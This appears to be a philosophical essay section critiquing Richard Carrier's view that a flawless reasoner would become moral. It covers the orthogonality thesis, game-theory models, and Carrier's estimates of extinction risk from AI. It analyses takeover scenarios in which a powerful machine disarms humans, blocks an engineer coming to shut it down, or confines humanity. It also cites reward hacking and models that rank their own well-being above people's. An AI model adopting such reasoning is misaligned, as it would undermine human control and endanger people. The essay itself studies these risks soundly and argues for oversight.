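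Unlike Carrier's account, this gives the machine a reason to change that does not depend on its current desires. But it requires more controversial assumptions. Mathematical mistakes often lead to contradictions, while a total devotion to paperclips may be consistent, so better reasoning might never expose the error. These realists also have to explain why the discovery would motivate a machine that cares only about paperclips.

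### The debate among philosophers

In a 2021 paper in the journal *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon objected that the standard argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. They said a machine would need general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goal one has. A generally intelligent machine could reason about ethics, and so could realize that its goal was bad.

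Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player that thinks of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and they ask why it would never conclude that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that the machine could reflect on its final goal but would rarely have a reason to revise it. He says it could consider the statement about killing all humans and reject it as false, because for this machine "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go. If the words meant "more suffering" instead, the machine could agree that the statement was true and still not care.

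He accepts that the machine would change its goal if three things were true: an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it will act on it. He is skeptical of this combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but does not rule it out. Even if all three were true, humans might not survive. If the true morality were to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

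Häggström also describes an exchange with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a paperclip maximizer could not look beyond its narrow goal and see that another was better. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some further standard. Carrier needs every rational agent to be something like this machine. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, but Carrier still needs an argument that it cannot.

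In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in the journal *Analysis*, the philosopher Leonard Dung examines whether moral realism and motivational internalism together would make a superintelligence moral. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and knowing them brings motivation, it seems it would have to be motivated to act morally.

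Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no motivation to follow it, but they say that such a professor doesn't genuinely judge anything to be right or wrong. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not made a sincere moral judgment.

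Under Carrier's version of internalism, a paperclip maximizer that still wanted paperclips after flawless reflection could sincerely judge that it ought to make them, and that judgment would be correct by his definition.

In 2020, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested more modestly that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He cited cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a highly intelligent system's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung answers that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it, and that a paperclip maximizer could write superb ethics papers without caring about their conclusions. This defends the possibility of such a machine, but Railton's suggestion is about what is likely. If systems that learn about morality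 usually come to care about it, paperclip maximizers could be possible but rare.

### Evidence from trained models

Dung thinks current methods of building AI give some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards that its makers define. Engineers can train systems to be very good at collecting almost any reward. Some systems playing video games have learned to score points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from almost any reward.

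The evidence from language models is more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models of different sizes to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and tested how well a single scale of value could explain each model's choices. Larger models' preferences were more coherent and more similar to one another's. Carrier might welcome this convergence, but the values were not consistently good. Some models weighed human lives differently by nationality or put their own well-being above that of some people. A simpler possible explanation for the convergence is that the models learn from much of the same text.

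Carrier could fairly reply that none of these models is the flawless and fully informed reasoner his claim describes, so their bad values do not refute it. Good behavior by a model would not do much to confirm his claim either, because companies train their models to be helpful and avoid harm. A better test would be to train a capable model to pursue a goal like making paperclips, give it no moral training, and see whether it abandoned the goal as its reasoning improved. Even then, the model would probably have learned from human writing, which is full of opinions about what is worth wanting.

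## A machine with power over humanity

Suppose a machine's highest goal is satisfaction, as Carrier thinks every rational agent's must be. It would treat people well if that were the best way to be satisfied. Carrier argues that treating others well is the best way for any rational agent living among others to be satisfied. His argument is hardest to defend for a machine so powerful that people can do little to help or hurt it.

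### Why wrongdoing usually backfires

In *The Objective Value Cascade*, Carrier says that immoral conduct is self-defeating in any social system, because other people respond to it and the wrongdoer has to live with being that sort of person. He infers that people are immoral only because they are too stupid, irrational or ignorant to see what they are doing to themselves. A machine that reasoned flawlessly from true facts would have none of these faults.

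Carrier gives the details in another article, *The Real Basis of a Moral World*, which treats morality as a kind of risk management. A drunk driver may well get home without hurting anyone, but the risk is still too high to be worth taking. Likewise, Carrier argues, people sometimes gain by acting immorally or lose by acting morally, but moral behavior gives the best odds of a good outcome.

His second reason draws on developmental psychology. Young children behave well because they fear punishment. Later they develop empathy, and healthy adults behave well because they want to be a certain kind of person. Carrier thinks we judge ourselves with the same brain systems we use to judge other people, so we have to deceive ourselves somewhat to be comfortable with a trait we despise in others.

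Carrier says that this psychology will benefit any self-aware animal "dependent on social interaction for its welfare", in every possible universe. Humans depend on social interaction, but a superintelligence with its own power stations, factories and repair robots might not. Its judgment of itself might not restrain it either. A human exploiter may feel bad because humans despise exploiters, but a machine that despised only inefficiency could exploit people efficiently and still think well of itself.

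Carrier's own theory gives some reason to expect this. He writes in his reply to Shafer-Landau that "moral facts are facts about social systems". In announcing his 2025 paper, he says that they derive from rationality together with the facts of the situation. If the situation changes enough, the moral facts may change too. A machine that nobody could hurt would have no more to fear from angry humans than Superman has from the enraged bear in Carrier's example.

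### When the victim cannot hit back

Carrier also relies on game theory, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how much the case for cooperating depends on retaliation. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If one exploits a cooperator, the exploiter gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both exploit, each gets 1. In a single round, with no chance to retaliate, exploiting always scores higher, because it gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against an exploiter.

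Repeating the game can change this. Suppose a machine plays against people who cooperate until it exploits them and then retaliate forever. The machine gives each round a fraction *w* of the weight of the round before, perhaps because it is impatient or because the game might end. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Exploiting people earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a weighted total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good for the machine whenever *w* is 0.5 or more.

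If people cannot retaliate, the machine gets 5 in every round, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*).

| Weight of each round relative to the last | Always cooperate | Exploit people who retaliate | Exploit people who cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 50 |

A machine that cares about the future has good reason to cooperate with people who can retaliate. Caring about the future gives it no such reason to cooperate with people who cannot, because defecting against them earns it 5 points in every round, while cooperating earns it 3.

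Carrier recommends a more forgiving strategy than permanent retaliation. It is a version of Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against plain Tit for Tat, a machine could alternate between exploiting and making amends, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation scores at least as well only if *w* is at least two-thirds. Carrier's version stops cooperating with repeat offenders, so a machine can't keep alternating this way, but it still works by lowering the exploiter's total score.

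Carrier claims that these findings hold for every real system "that match[es] the model", whatever the points stand for. In a comment on the value cascade, he says that even people in a simulated world, free to change its physics and their own psychology, could not escape game theory. He is right about that, but kindness is not always the best strategy in game theory. A player whose victims can't respond does best by exploiting them, unless the player cares about them.

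Carrier could reply that even a very powerful machine would seldom be sure it was safe. Suppose exploiting people earns 5 points a round but carries some chance, each round, that they destroy the machine and it earns nothing more. If *w* is 0.99, a chance of about 0.7% per round is enough to make cooperation the better choice. So a patient machine would have reason to treat people well even if they were only a small threat, but it would also have reason to remove the threat. It might lose many points once by disarming people, but after that it could safely collect 5 points every round.

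### Freeing a trapped person

Carrier has another argument that does not depend on fear. He says a perfectly rational machine with his four core values would try to maximize empowerment for all sentient agents. By empowerment he means the range of options open to an agent, or its degrees of freedom. He develops the argument in *How Not to Live in Zardoz*, in a section on the general problem of moral AI, and summarizes it in *The Objective Value Cascade*.

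For example, Carrier says that the machine would free a person trapped in a room, other things being equal, because this gives the person more options. It would not free a prisoner from jail, because everyone else would lose more by living in a society without a working justice system than the prisoner would gain.

Carrier gives two reasons why the machine would care about other people's options. One is that giving people more options also gives the machine more, and makes it more efficient at reaching its goals. The other is that it would recognize that its own satisfaction is not objectively more important than anyone else's.

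The first reason is often a good one. Free people invent things, trade and notice mistakes, so a machine could gain a great deal by leaving them free. But they can also compete with the machine for land and electricity, or switch it off. Whether their freedom widens the machine's options depends on how they would use it and whether the machine could do the same work better itself. If the person trapped in the room were an engineer on the way to shut the machine down, opening the door would reduce the machine's options.

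Carrier's two examples avoid this problem by adding up everyone's empowerment, but that takes the second reason for granted. The machine may well see that its satisfaction has no special objective importance. But since Carrier denies stance-independent value, nobody else's satisfaction has any either, and he acknowledges that the machine's own will still be more important to it subjectively. In *The Real Basis of a Moral World*, he also insists that every moral system rests on self-interest, though he thinks self-interest properly understood calls for generosity. So before he can conclude that the machine would adopt an impartial standard, he has to show that doing so serves its own interests.

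Even an impartial machine might not leave people free. The rule that keeps the prisoner in jail allows the machine to confine anyone whose freedom takes more from others than it gives that person. If the machine judged that humans were a danger to one another, or to a much larger population of digital minds, the same rule could justify confining humanity. Carrier would presumably say that a well-informed machine would find less drastic solutions. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on how the machine counts options and whose it counts.

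Carrier says another of his articles, *Will AI Be Our Moses?*, explains why every moral agent has to think for itself about morality, and how people can recognize a change in morality as progress. If that includes people, they should not simply accept a machine's verdict that they would be better off confined. But rejecting the verdict would not protect them if they had no power to resist confinement.

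### Why not keep slaves?

The commenter who thought Carrier's computer would want servants had first asked why it would not make itself a harem of slaves. Carrier replied that the computer would care about slaves no more than the commenter cared about stabbing themselves in the eye to earn a diet gumball.

The commenter then asked why a computer that could calculate everything would share power with anyone, since it would have complete power over people and unlimited pleasures. Carrier had praised the pleasure of discovering the world with others, but this machine would already know everything. The commenter compared it to Yahweh, who has slaves and answers to no one. The commenter also claimed to live happily by using other people and getting around the law.

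Carrier answered that the commenter was ignoring the article, which is about the desires a machine would choose, not why anyone should be moral. He also said the commenter was describing psychopathy, doubted that they were really happy, and advised them to see a therapist. He referred them to *The Real Basis of a Moral World* for his views on morality. But the commenter was asking about a machine that doesn't need anyone, and that article is mostly about creatures that need one another.

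Carrier is right that a machine without human desires would have no built-in wish to dominate people. However, an agent can want slaves as a means to something else. Human slaveholders mostly wanted cotton, sugar and money, and a machine that wanted people to build data centers could force them to do it without enjoying their obedience. If people were no use to it, it would have no reason to enslave them, but it might still take their farmland for solar panels.

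*The Real Basis of a Moral World* discusses Plato's suggestion in *The Republic* that rulers should get the public to behave by teaching it useful falsehoods. Carrier argues that this always ends in misery and tyranny, because nearly everyone eventually notices and the rulers must terrorize or kill those who do. This is a reasonable lesson from human history. But a machine with its own robots would not depend, as human tyrants do, on soldiers, police and officials who might turn on it. Its subjects' misery would be a failure by its own standards only if it cared about them.

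Carrier answers that a rational machine would choose to care. He anticipates the objection that empathy and honesty would restrict the machine and reduce its empowerment, and he calls this superficial thinking. He says that empathy makes many satisfactions available that a selfish agent cannot have, and that these far outweigh the restrictions.

The earlier game shows that he has a point. Suppose the machine has empathy, so that each point a person gets is worth a fraction *e* of a point to the machine. Exploiting a helpless person still earns it 5, since the person gets 0. Cooperating earns it 3 + 3*e*, which is better if *e* is more than two-thirds. With full empathy (*e* = 1), cooperating earns 6, so the empathetic machine is more satisfied than the selfish one, which gets 5, even though the person could never have retaliated.

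But a machine that can edit its desires has other ways to get more than 5. It could make itself enjoy the proceeds of exploitation twice as much, which would bring it 10. Or it could direct its capacity for shared joy at someone other than us, for example by filling a building with simulated minds designed to be constantly delighted. Their happiness would be easier to provide than ours, and sharing it would give the machine no reason to spare humans. Empathy with humans also means sharing their suffering, but Carrier describes compassion here only as access to their joys.

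Once people can neither reward nor punish the machine, Carrier's case depends on the machine choosing to have empathy, and specifically empathy for humans. People who already have empathy would rarely give it up, and they are right to value what it brings them. But Carrier needs a reason that would persuade a machine that lacks empathy and has easier ways to satisfy itself.

### Carrier's odds of extinction

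Around 2011, Carrier answered emailed questions from an interviewer who was asking experts about the risks of AI. He gave a 10% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. He thought it more than 90% likely that *Homo sapiens* would eventually disappear by choice, as people turned themselves into some kind of machine.

Carrier distinguished two kinds of badly made AI that might cause involuntary extinction. The first has more power than its makers realize and causes trouble, but people can still take that power away. He thought this was probably inevitable and would probably kill some people, and he compared it to the *Titanic* and Three Mile Island. He put the chance that it would wipe out humanity below 10<sup>−20</sup>. The second has so much power that people cannot take it away. He put the chance of ever getting such an AI below 10<sup>−20</sup>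 too, but the chance of extinction if one did exist at 0.33 to 0.67.

A probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> is less than the chance of picking one particular second at random from two hundred times the age of the universe. Carrier's reason was that AI depends on people, who run the power grid, can smash or bomb the servers, and can shut down the internet by hand. An AI that tried to build its own robots, power supplies and factories would need a long time, and people would notice and stop it. He expected humans to be merging with machines anyway by the time machines had their own infrastructure.

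That is a reason to think a takeover would be difficult, but it cannot justify a figure like 10<sup>−20</sup>. People might not notice what the machine was doing, or disagree about whether to stop it, or depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Carrier warned in the interview against underestimating AI's ability to outsmart us. He also said that if human-level AI first arrived in fifty years, when a single room might hold all the equipment needed to improve it, it would probably become vastly more intelligent than humans within days. People would then have much less time to see the danger.

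The overall risk estimate depends almost entirely on this figure. Multiplying 10<sup>−20</sup> by 0.67 gives a risk too small to matter. If the chance of an uncontrollable AI is instead 1%, and Carrier's other figures stay the same, the risk of extinction from it is between 0.33% and 0.67%. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is about 26 to 54 million.

None of these odds depend on a superintelligence becoming moral. Carrier expected humanity to be safe because people could pull the plug. If they could not, he thought extinction was about as likely as not. He also considered godlike AIs running simulations inhabited by digitized humans, where any AI could decide to delete its simulation. He thought one AI going rogue would not end humanity because there would be many others. He did not say that the AIs would be too rational to delete their simulations. This is consistent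 with his later theory, since a badly made AI might not reason well, but it means that his low estimate is not evidence for moral convergence.

Several readers who discussed the interview online found him wildly overconfident. One pointed out that his low figure for controllable AI follows from how he defined it. He described it as AI over which "we will prevail", and humanity is unlikely to be wiped out by something it defeats. The definition doesn't support his equally low figure for the chance of an uncontrollable AI.

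Others disputed his wider claim that all risks of human extinction are too small to be worth ranking, and that asteroids and supervolcanoes far outrank anything people might do. One offered nuclear war as a counterexample. Another replied that a nuclear war, though terrible, would probably leave survivors, but thought it unreasonable to give engineered pandemics less than a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. One reader defended Carrier, saying that his view made more sense than Yudkowsky's and that most ordinary people would think so too. These readers argued about his probabilities, not his moral theory, and he does not seem to have answered them. His replies about slaves and empathy were to readers of his own blog.

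Despite his low estimate, Carrier supported work on AI safety. He said that he followed and supported the Singularity Institute, a research organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. He thought that even AI developers took the risks too lightly, and he wanted every project on human-level AI to include an expert who monitored the work and had the power to impose safeguards. He estimated that this would cost no more than $250,000 a year for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He also wanted much more spending on research into moral reasoning, partly because it would help people understand and improve human behavior.

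Carrier's main recommendation was to limit the power of the first human-level AIs and then use them to learn how to make AI friendly, just as people need a ship to test before they can learn much about making ships safe. This recommendation fits his moral theory better than his confidence in rational machines does. In *The Real Basis of a Moral World*, he says that a society should keep making it harder to profit from bad behavior, which people can do with a machine only while they have some power over it.
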